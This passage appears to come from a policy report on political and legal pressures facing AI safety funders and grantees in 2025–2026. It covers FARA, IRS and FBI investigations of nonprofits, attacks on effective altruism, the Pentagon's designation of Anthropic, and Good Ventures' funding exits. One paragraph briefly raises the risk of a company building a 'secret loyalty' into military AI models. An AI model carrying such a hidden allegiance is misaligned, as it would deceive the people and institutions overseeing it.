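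FARA has eight exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2024). Four matter most here:

- **Academic and scientific work.** This covers genuine research, but regulations withdraw it from anyone who also engages in political activities for the foreign principal. A university team could study secret loyalties for a British foundation, but might lose the exemption if it then promoted an audit bill at the foundation's request.
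- **Legal representation.** A lawyer can represent a foreign client in court or in agency proceedings if the lawyer discloses who the client is.
- **Registered lobbying.** Someone who lobbies for a private foreign principal can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, which requires much less paperwork and carries no "foreign agent" label. This is not available for work on behalf of a foreign government or party.
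- **Work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest.** FARA.us' *What is FARA?*, a law firm's guide, describes this as covering work that furthers genuine commercial, industrial or financial operations. That suits a company better than a charity.

The Justice Department plans to widen the FARA exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), but has set no date. Some members of Congress instead want to expand registration. The proposed FRONT Act would make certain nonprofits register if they receive funds from a "foreign country of concern", according to Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. Receiving the money would be enough to require registration, as it was under Georgia's 2024 law.

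A careful foreign donor can state in the grant agreement that the recipient chooses its own policies, and then not interfere in those choices. The recipient can also ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion. Some American groups avoid the problem by refusing foreign money. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Congress that it had adopted such a policy fairly recently, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026). Weissman was correcting earlier testimony, after a congressman pointed out that the group had once received money from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation.

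### The 2026 letters to the Justice Department and the FBI

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, had registered under FARA. He cited as "political activities" work that many policy researchers do every year. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a tracker from a group that studies nonprofit law, lists his examples as co-hosting a conference on AI safety in San Francisco and answering the US government's requests for public comment.

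The 2026 letters were mainly about data centres. On 4 June three House Republicans, led by Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the co-chairs of the president's science council for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2026). On 21 July Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans asked the department whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should be registered under FARA, and whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence over technology policy (Rep. Lance Gooden's office, 2026).

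Cotton and Gooden both named Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. Gooden also named the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Singham told the New York Times in 2023 that he did not take instructions from any government or party. Because he lives abroad, he can be a foreign principal despite his American citizenship.

All three letters relied on *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. The report describes Chinese and Russian state media coverage hostile to US data centres, Singham's network, and foreign billionaires' gifts to American advocacy groups. The state media articles are real and openly attributed, but they don't show that Americans acted on them. The claims about Singham's network are more substantial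 because they draw on a New York Times investigation, which found that its groups shared staff, offices and content, and that the content closely matched Chinese government positions. But these findings don't establish that Beijing directed the groups' work on AI.

The evidence about billionaires is much weaker. According to the report, foreign donors have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, but the figure for 12 groups that oppose data centres is $39 million, about 2% of that. The report's "cleanest single chain" begins with a $1,255,000 grant that Wyss's foundation made to a financial reform charity in 2024. The charity's sister organisation was one of more than 230 groups that signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a moratorium on data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a moratorium bill 107 days later. This sequence doesn't show that the grant paid for work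 on data centres, or that Wyss asked for any.

The reports behind the June House letter did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and American campaigns, as Portuondo noted in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026). Food & Water Watch, which organised the moratorium letter, called the accusations "disingenuous attacks" tied to large technology companies and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution. When asked that day whether China was funding the movement, President Trump said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

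None of the three letters names a group that works mainly on AI-enabled power concentration. But Cotton cited an event that Sanders held on "the existential threat of AI", because two of its four speakers were Chinese academics with government roles. AI safety groups often invite Chinese scientists to discuss shared risks, so they could easily face a similar complaint.

#### What the government did next

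A grand jury was already investigating Singham by late June, according to a single unnamed source cited in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026). Trump's position then changed, and on 14 September he posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Two days later the Justice Department issued a public reminder that unregistered foreign agents can face civil and criminal penalties.

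Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, treated the reminder as a threat to opponents of AI. The timing supports that reading, but the department identified no particular protests. The announcement was unusual, and two lawyers, Aaron and Hickey, discussed it in a podcast, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026). It also followed a quiet period. According to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors in February 2025 to limit criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling espionage. Wiley thought the reminder might signal more enforcement soon.

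Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections, as Franzen reported, so Guthrie is due to lose the committee's chair in January. A similar House investigation of four environmental groups ended in 2019 after the same change of control, according to ICNL. However, Gooden and Cotton had sent their requests to the Justice Department, which does not need a committee's permission to continue.

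## Government pressure on funders and dependence on governments

When the Justice Department issued its reminder about foreign agents in September 2026, it and the IRS had been under orders for a year to look for people who fund political violence. There is no public record of a federal agency taking formal action against an AI safety funder over its grants. But a funder that fears an inquiry may drop a grant even if no official acts. Many grantees also rely on governments for contracts, access or money, which officials can take away.

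### Two orders to investigate funders

President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-7, on 25 September 2025, about two weeks after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In the memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (The White House, 2025), Trump cited Kirk's killing, the 2024 killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on his own life, and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. He argued that this violence came from organised campaigns, so investigators should pursue the organisations and money behind it as well as the attackers.

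The memorandum directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate "institutional and individual funders" who sponsor or assist politically violent crimes. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on reporting suspicious transactions. The head of the IRS must ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence or domestic terrorism "directly or indirectly", and must refer any that do to the Justice Department.

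Paying for violence was already illegal, and the memorandum created no new crime, but its vagueness worries many charities. Trump listed beliefs he considered common among the attackers, including anti-capitalism, anti-Americanism and hostility to traditional views on family and religion. A foundation can't know whether an official will treat a grantee's criticism of AI companies as anti-capitalism, or whether "indirectly" covers a grant to a group that co-sponsored a protest where someone attacked a police officer. Many AI safety groups have foreign donors and international partners. The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *North America federal strategy targets domestic terrorism* (2025) warned that advocacy groups and their donors would face scrutiny, particularly those with such ties.

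On 4 December, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors and federal agents how to carry out the order. *Bondi Memo on Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (Bondi, 2025) asked the FBI to list groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism. It also asked the FBI to re-examine suspicious events from the previous five years and identify anyone who had financed the participants. Bondi told prosecutors to consider tax crimes when they suspected extremist groups of defrauding the IRS, and ordered cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of such groups' leaders.

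A footnote to Bondi's memo forbids agents to open an investigation "based solely on" activities that the First Amendment protects. This limit is weak because an agent needs only one additional reason, such as a tip or a bank's report of an unusual payment, and the two orders encourage more tips and more such reports. Brzozowski (2025) argued in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* that the memo hollowed out safeguards dating from the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed government spying on political groups.

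Neither order mentions AI. Lobbying for audits of AI models is very different from the conduct they describe. Organising demonstrations against police use of AI is closer to it, because a charity cannot control how everyone who attends behaves.

### What agencies have done

In March 2026, CBS News reported that FBI and IRS agents were forming an initiative to investigate nonprofits for possible links to domestic terrorism. In April, the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that 15 IRS employees were working on this effort at the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026).

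These employees matter because the IRS usually examines charities through civil audits. An audit begins with a letter or meeting, followed by requests for information, so the charity knows about it and can respond. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Vow to Amp Up Audits Puts Tax-Exempt Entities in Crosshairs* (2025) described the apparent emphasis on criminal investigation as new. A criminal investigation can go on for months before the charity learns of it, and it can send staff to prison.

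The clearest evidence that the orders led to investigations is part of an internal IRS memo that the New York Times obtained in November 2026. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes the Times report, which said the IRS had started at least four criminal investigations as part of the administration's campaign against left-wing groups. The pages the newspaper saw did not name the subjects, and nobody outside the government knows whether the investigations are still open.

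According to Walker (2026), in *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups*, IRS officials had also looked at the finances of people protesting outside an immigration jail in Newark, including their Venmo records. They then reviewed several organisations that the administration believed were funding the protests. Officials used facial recognition to help identify some of the protesters. This is a small example of what many people in the field fear, which is that a government could identify everyone at a protest and check their payments with the cooperation of far fewer officials.

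Prosecutors charged the Southern Poverty Law Center, and the case led three donor-advised fund sponsors to freeze grants. According to *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* (Nomani, 2026), a grand jury has issued subpoenas in its investigation of Singham, who put $285 million into a Goldman Sachs philanthropy fund and two shell companies that passed it to activist groups. The House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed two of those groups, which accused it of a McCarthy-era "witch hunt", according to *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era 'witch hunt'* (Dorgan, 2026).

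### Plans that the government has not confirmed

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior IRS official had drawn up a list of potential targets that included major Democratic donors. The administration wanted to put Trump's allies in the agency's criminal division and reduce the role of IRS lawyers in its cases, according to a repost of the Journal's *Trump Team Plans IRS Overhaul to Enable Pursuit of Left-Leaning Groups*. Members of Congress asked the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters to investigate (House Ways and Means Committee Democrats, *Media Report of IRS Targeting*).

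The second major report was *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey, 2026), published in the New York Post on 27 August 2026. It cited three unnamed sources who said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the IRS could revoke the tax exemptions of left-wing nonprofits such as the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Two of the sources said that Bessent's closest advisers were drafting a "blueprint". The Post called the plan part of a Trump-backed crackdown on "bogus" charities, and reported that the IRS could fine charities allegedly tied to political violence, protests or radical ideologies, or revoke their exemptions.

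Six days later two Democratic senators, identified by Common Dreams as Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, wrote to Bessent and Bisignano. In the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they noted that officials reportedly wanted to finish "a good chunk of the crackdown" before the midterm elections. They asked for the blueprint, the names of the officials who had recommended particular charities for review, and the legal test for "indirectly" financing violence. They set a deadline of 15 September.

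None of the three organisations that Franey named is publicly known to have lost its tax exemption. This is only weak evidence that the plan was abandoned or never existed, because revocation can take years. Bisignano had already told senators that Trump's statements about opponents had "no influence" on the IRS. According to Doggett and Sewell (2026), two House Democrats, he also told a House committee that he was committed "100 percent" to keeping political targeting out of audits and revocations. In September, the two Democrats were still asking which office was supposed to answer their April letter to him.

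Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, sued the IRS and the Treasury in April 2026 for their records on how they were carrying out the orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. Internal Revenue Service*. The suit asks only for documents, although the Post described it as a suit over illegal use of the tax code against opponents. Winning would not stop an investigation, but the documents could help a charity that later had to defend itself in court.

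### The law against political audits

Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for certain officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer. It covers the president, the vice president, the Treasury secretary and White House staff, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett (2026). An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. Deliberately breaking the law can lead to five years in prison.

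If Bessent's advisers asked the IRS to investigate the Open Society Foundations, they might have broken this law. But NSPM-7 orders the IRS to look for a kind of conduct and does not name a charity. A president may give such an order, and an official can write one with particular organisations in mind. The statute also does not cover the attorney general, who wrote the December memo, and it exempts some written requests from the Treasury secretary that follow a change in tax policy. Enforcement depends on an inspector general whom the president can dismiss and a Justice Department the president controls.

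In 2013, the complaints of political targeting came from conservatives. The inspector general found that in early 2010 the IRS had begun using inappropriate criteria to pick out groups applying for tax exemption, which delayed their applications before the 2012 election. *IRS Targeting of January 6 Protesters*, by the conservative legal group Judicial Watch, quotes these findings. IRS staff had searched for names such as "Tea Party", and a later inspector general's report found that they had also used left-leaning terms such as "Occupy". The Senate Finance Committee investigated for two years, the Justice Department charged nobody, and the IRS apologised in a 2017 settlement.

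The earlier dispute was about how IRS staff sorted applications, and investigators did not find that the White House had ordered the sorting. The current dispute began with a president's written orders, although those orders concern violence. Both show that delay alone can harm a group, since an applicant that waits two years for its exemption may lose its donors even if the IRS eventually grants it.

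More than 3,700 nonprofits publicly objected to the current policy, and some leaders in conservative philanthropy also warned against it, according to American Oversight's *Protect Democracy Sues for Records on Reported Trump Administration Efforts to Investigate*. There is a reasonable case for stricter enforcement. Both parties think the IRS supervises tax-exempt organisations too loosely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Defend Tax-Exempts as Trump Cracks Down* (2026), but Democrats doubt this administration would apply the rules evenly.

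The November elections may do more than section 7217 to restrain officials. Wyden, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, is in line to chair it in January. He could then subpoena the documents that he could only request in September.

### The attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026, senior officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped start it in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Its supporters have since helped build and fund much of the AI safety field, including Coefficient Giving.

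*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration argued that their policies would make the US fall behind China. Trump said of an AI takeover that "the whole thing is a hoax".

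Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described effective altruism as an easy political target because 70% of its members lean left and many are young, white, male and highly educated. The attacks do not seem to have persuaded the public. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reported that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began.

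Press coverage soon focused on the donors. On 15 September, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), published by Fox News, called Moskovitz a Democratic "megadonor" and reported critics' claims that his network was running a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. Two days later, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Journalists normally report on who funds advocacy, and the people behind these grants have a lot of influence over AI policy. But Moskovitz could also read the coverage in light of the reported IRS list that included major Democratic donors. Nothing public indicates that he is on the list, and he has no way to check.

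The closest thing to formal action against an AI funder was a House Oversight Committee letter about possible self-dealing at OpenAI. In spring 2026 the committee wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his personal investments and whether money given to OpenAI's charitable arm had been "diverted for unintended uses", according to Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing*. The committee would have had reason to ask these questions whatever the charity funded.

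### How a small risk can stop a grant

Suppose a funder gives $500 million a year and is considering a $2 million grant to a charity that investigates the government's use of AI for surveillance. The funder believes that a federal inquiry would disrupt 10% of a year's giving, because staff would have to answer subpoenas, lawyers would hold up payments and some donors would leave. The numbers are only illustrative:

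1. An inquiry would cost $500 million × 10% = $50 million of giving.
2. If the grant makes an inquiry 0.5 percentage points more likely, its expected cost is 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000.
3. If the grant makes an inquiry 4 percentage points more likely, its expected cost is 4% × $50 million = $2 million, which cancels the value of the grant.

The funder could instead spend the $2 million on something safe. With a 0.5-point increase, the surveillance grant is better only if it does at least 12.5% more good than the safe one. With a 4-point increase, it has to do at least twice as much good. A programme officer may believe a project is excellent but be unable to show that it is twice as good as the alternatives.

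Now suppose that smaller funders consider the same grant, and that an inquiry would again disrupt 10% of their giving.

| Annual giving | Giving lost in an inquiry | Expected cost of a 0.5-point rise | Expected cost of a 4-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | $250,000 | $2 million |
| $50 million | $5 million | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $5,000 | $40,000 |

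The risk hardly affects the smallest funder's decision because it has so little giving to lose. An inquiry might well disrupt a larger share of its work, since it has fewer lawyers and staff. But even if it lost half a year's giving, a 4-point rise in the risk would add only $200,000 to its expected loss, a tenth of the grant.

Funding several causes increases the deterrent further. If 80% of the large funder's money goes to malaria and farm animals, $40 million of the $50 million loss would fall on work unrelated to AI. The staff who run those programmes would have good reason to object to the grant, whereas a donor who funds only work on AI and power has no other programmes to protect.

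The New York Post estimated that, without their tax exemptions, the Soros network would have owed $163.6 million in federal income tax for 2024 and the smaller Southern Poverty Law Center about $354,000. Losing donors who want a deduction would probably hurt the Center more than the tax would.

An official can raise a funder's estimate of the risk with almost no effort, through a speech or a leaked plan. This works less well on a funder that the official already attacks regularly. If the administration would denounce Coefficient whatever it funded, rejecting one more grant would do little to protect it. The funder's calculation also omits the value of resisting. If every large funder withdraws, officials learn that threats work and may make more of them.

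The obvious remedy is for smaller, more specialised donors to make the riskiest grants. A large funder can help by paying for their research and administration. It should not give them money to make a grant it is afraid to make itself, because a subpoena would reveal the arrangement, which would look like concealment.

### Whether foundations have behaved this way

If the calculation is right, we should expect large funders with many programmes to give up politically exposed grants first, without necessarily reducing their total giving. The Gates Foundation, which gives billions of dollars a year, mostly for global health, may be an example. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that the foundation was ending its grants through funds managed by Arabella Advisors, a consultancy that Republicans had attacked for its links to Democratic causes. The foundation described this as a business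 decision.

Other large foundations increased their giving. MacArthur promised to pay out at least 6% of its assets in 2025 and 2026, above the legal minimum of about 5%. The Freedom Together Foundation, which has several billion dollars and supports democracy and workers' organisations, raised its payout to 10%. The much smaller Marguerite Casey Foundation planned to give $130 million in 2025, more than five times its usual amount. More than 700 foundations signed a joint statement defending their freedom to choose whom they support.

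A funder's size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it will speak out. Freedom Together has a lot to lose, but its main purpose is the kind of work that officials are attacking, so staying quiet would defeat that purpose. The joint statement is weaker evidence of courage, because each of its 700 signatories bears only a small part of the risk.

Surveys can show that foundations are worried, but not how much the worry has changed what they do. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys foundations and charities, reported widespread concern among their leaders in *A Sector in Crisis* (2025). A worried foundation might cancel grants, hire a lawyer or only remove a few words from its website. Its leaders may also not want to tell a surveyor that they gave in to pressure. A survey that counts every foundation equally can also miss the most important effect, because one cautious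 funder with $500 million can matter more to a small field than a hundred bolder ones with $1 million each.

Coefficient's total giving is also a weak test, because a funder can expand while choosing safer projects. Coefficient Giving says its giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and Fox News reported in September 2026 that the organisation was considering a $1 billion push on AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. That work might embarrass a company, but it is much less likely to provoke a president than an investigation of how federal agencies use AI.

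Foundations' tax returns would provide better evidence because they list individual grants. Researchers could classify grants by political exposure and compare how large and small foundations changed their grantmaking after September 2025. Most returns for 2026 will not be public until well into 2027.

### Grantees that need a government's cooperation

Some of the organisations best placed to study AI and power also work for governments. RAND, a large American research organisation, gets most of its revenue from federal agencies and has received grants from Coefficient for work on AI. Its federal contracts give its researchers access to officials and classified information that an independent group could not get, but could also make RAND reluctant to publish a study of how a president might misuse military AI. A donor who wants such a study can pay a university or a group without federal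 contracts to do it, and ask RAND's researchers to review the technical parts.

Fellowships create a different dependence on government, because officials must agree to take the fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient has funded heavily, pays for people with expertise in AI and other technologies to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Putting knowledgeable people in government helps prevent power concentration, since an official who understands an AI system is better able to notice and refuse an improper order. But if Coefficient also funded a lawsuit against an agency, that agency might turn away the next Horizon fellow. Lost placements would offset some of the lawsuit's benefit, even if it succeeded.

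A donor can also fund research jointly with a government. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners included Anthropic, Canada's AI safety institute and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Sharing the cost lets a donor support more research and use the government's experts and computing power. However, ministers can change the institute's priorities. Earlier in 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Research into controlling AI systems fits the new priorities well, but research into how ministers could use obedient AI systems against citizens might need another funder.

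#### The 2025 aid cuts

The damage was greatest where a government had been the main funder. For decades the US funded many of the groups that help activists under hostile governments, including their work on surveillance and censorship. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and then cancelled most of it.

The Open Technology Fund, which pays for encrypted messaging and tools that get around censorship, received a letter in March ending its federal grant. It sued, and the administration reversed the decision. The National Endowment for Democracy, which supports activists and journalists in about a hundred countries, had to sue for money that Congress had already approved. In August a judge ordered the government to release it, but by then the endowment had laid off staff and many of its grantees had stopped work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which had mapped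 surveillance and detention camps in Xinjiang, paused some of its research on China when its American funding stopped.

Private donors could not easily fill such a gap. The endowment alone had an annual budget of about $315 million, almost 80 times the maximum that Jaan Tallinn's fund has set aside for its 2026 Freedom Track. Donors can do more by covering a few months of salaries and legal costs while a group fights for its money. They can also give steadily to one or two groups in each country, so that some people who understand local surveillance can keep working whatever the US government decides.

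### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can affect donors by threatening the company their wealth comes from. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm" the armed forces.

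The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

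Anthropic and the Pentagon each raised a real concern about AI-enabled power concentration. Anthropic was trying to stop a government from using its models for mass surveillance of citizens. The Pentagon did not want a private company to retain influence over military systems, since a chief executive might use that influence to build a secret loyalty into them. Independent auditors could address both concerns better than giving either side sole control.

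The dispute also matters to the charities that expect to receive Anthropic's money. The co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, so a 10% fall in the shares would reduce its value by $11.2 billion, more than five times what Coefficient expected to give in 2026. The lost military contracts are small by comparison, but other customers might leave if they feared losing their own government work. A co-founder considering whether to fund a lawsuit against the Pentagon's use of AI therefore has to ask whether officials would punish the company, leaving less money for every other cause the pledge might support.

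So far the dispute has not destroyed that wealth. Anthropic fought the designation in court and still completed a record stock-market listing in November. Donors who hold its shares can reduce the risk by selling some and putting the proceeds into a foundation or donor-advised fund with ordinary investments. The foundation would still have to deal with the IRS, but the Pentagon could no longer shrink its budget by cancelling a contract. Many employees cannot do this until spring 2027, and until then a single government announcement could move the share price their future giving depends on.

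## How concern for a donor's reputation changes which grants are made

A donor with nothing to fear from officials may still refuse a grant because it would associate them with certain people or ideas. The best-documented example is Good Ventures, because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's staff and a former grantee argued in public about what it would fund. According to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Cari Tuna, she and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient finds and investigates projects, and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them.

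### The 2024 exits

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It planned to keep increasing its grants in the remaining areas. It said working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", and it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in and had time for. It expected to miss some valuable opportunities and hoped other donors would fund them.

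Good Ventures, not Coefficient's staff, made this decision. Berger (2024) shared the announcement on an online forum in *An update from Good Ventures*, and wrote in the discussion that his staff would face somewhat more constraints on what they could recommend.

Neither organisation published a full list of the areas, so readers assembled their own, which included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research into whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In December, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024) added many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI. Benjamin Todd had just evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he had seen which groups were looking for new donors. He warned that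 the categories were his own.

None of the funding exits that people have named involved a project on AI-enabled power concentration. They are still relevant because work on that problem often needs political allies, and some of the groups that lost support worked on AI policy.

Moskovitz said in the forum discussion that every subject he funded also took time, energy and political influence, and that he had less of these to spare than money. For example, he was anxious about retribution for his national political work that year, and he thought research on AI experience might lead people to believe that all concern about AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". But he objected to readers who reduced this to public relations, and called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame".

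Some of his reasons were moral, such as not wanting to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. A donor who refuses a grant for that reason may not care whether anyone else finds out. Conscience and concern for reputation can lead to the same refusal, so readers cannot tell from a list of grants which one was responsible.

### Oliver Habryka's account

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong, the rationality community's main online forum. Lightcone was among the groups that lost Good Ventures' support. Habryka gave his account of what happened in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, an April 2025 podcast by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton.

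He argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Coefficient could recommend. A project had to be "obviously low reputational risk", not just low risk, because Coefficient's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

If he is right, reputational screening removes many more projects than the donor himself would reject. Suppose a think tank wants to study how a president could misuse military AI, and one of its researchers used to work for a controversial senator. Moskovitz might not mind after a ten-minute explanation, but the project won't be funded if nobody gets the chance to explain it to him.

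Habryka had lost funding, so he had an interest in the dispute. He also based much of his account on conversations with unnamed people at or close to Coefficient. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and wrote that Habryka was unhappy about this too. Coefficient declined to record a reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read out. One reader objected in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that the account left out Moskovitz's sense of moral responsibility for what his money did. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had disputed specific misinterpretations but confirmed the broad outline.

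Moskovitz's own comments confirm the account's claim that some projects did not get funding because of their category, but not its claim that staff had no way to argue for an exception. He wrote that he had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem" by looking at individual grants, but could not predict which ones he would later regret. He also did not trust Coefficient's judgement enough, so he used broader categories. Berger had written earlier in 2024 that Tuna wanted to be more involved in Coefficient's work, which should have given staff more chances to make their case.

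### The dispute over right-of-centre AI policy

Habryka also claimed in 2024 that Coefficient would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's active role in the Democratic Party and said he had pieced it together from things he had heard.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient's grants on AI governance and policy, responded to this claim soon after the November 2024 election. He confirmed that Good Ventures had told Coefficient "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he wrote that the boundary was fuzzy and might move, and that it was far from the blanket refusal Habryka described. Good Ventures still funded groups that worked with Republicans, such as the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in the offices of both parties.

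Muehlhauser added that Coefficient regularly offered right-of-centre projects to other donors. His team considered AI policy work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", partly because most people in the field were personally left of centre. It had searched for such projects for years and found only a few that it thought would do enough good. Millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for them, but strong projects were scarce, so he invited anyone who wanted to start one to apply.

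Habryka disputed this. He argued that the other donors rejected most of Coefficient's recommendations, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged, so a recommendation to them was worth much less than one to Good Ventures. He also argued that Coefficient's staff might not know the people who could do this work, because its earlier choices had kept those people away.

Both could be right about the shortage. A grantmaker can have money ready and receive few good applications, while capable conservatives don't apply because they expect a refusal. Asking conservative policy experts who had never applied whether they had considered it, and why they decided against it, would be more informative than counting applications, which would not settle the matter.

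Before 2024, Coefficient had no general objection to funding the right. It made three grants for immigration policy work to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins, and in 2021 it funded criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. These grants were for other subjects, and they don't show whether Coefficient was still willing to fund conservative groups after Good Ventures changed its policy.

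#### Which grants ended and which continued

The clearest record of an exit concerns the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning technology think tank. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records a $423,500 grant in July 2024 for research and advocacy on AI safety policy. It calls this an "exit grant", meaning a final payment to help the organisation while it finds other donors, but gives no reason for the exit.

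The think tank found money elsewhere. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists a two-year, $1.7 million grant in 2025 for a project to strengthen American self-government. A large mainstream foundation was therefore willing to be associated with the group, but its grant was for work on federal government and did not directly replace the lost AI policy funding.

Coefficient stayed involved in politics. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes a grant of $3 million over two years to the lobbying group. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the group's affiliated charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Impala, a website that compiles data on charities, lists a 2024 grant to the lobbying group from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Coefficient's 501(c)(4).

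These grants are good evidence that Coefficient was willing to pay for lobbying in the year of the exits, but they don't show much about its attitude toward the political right, because Americans for Responsible Innovation works with both parties and has Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, on its board.

#### What has changed since

On 1 October 2025 Coefficient announced that Good Ventures had reopened some of the areas it had left. Good Ventures would again support research on the moral status of AI systems, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. Research into how AI might enable a coup could fall under either of the last two. Coefficient did not consider this a large change, since it was already working with more donors outside Good Ventures.

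The person choosing the grants has also changed. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney took charge of its work on US AI policy in July 2026. He has worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, which both favour free markets, and at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and now concentrates on international policy. Watney probably knows many more conservative policy experts than his predecessors did, which should help if a lack of contacts was partly responsible for the shortage.

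| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
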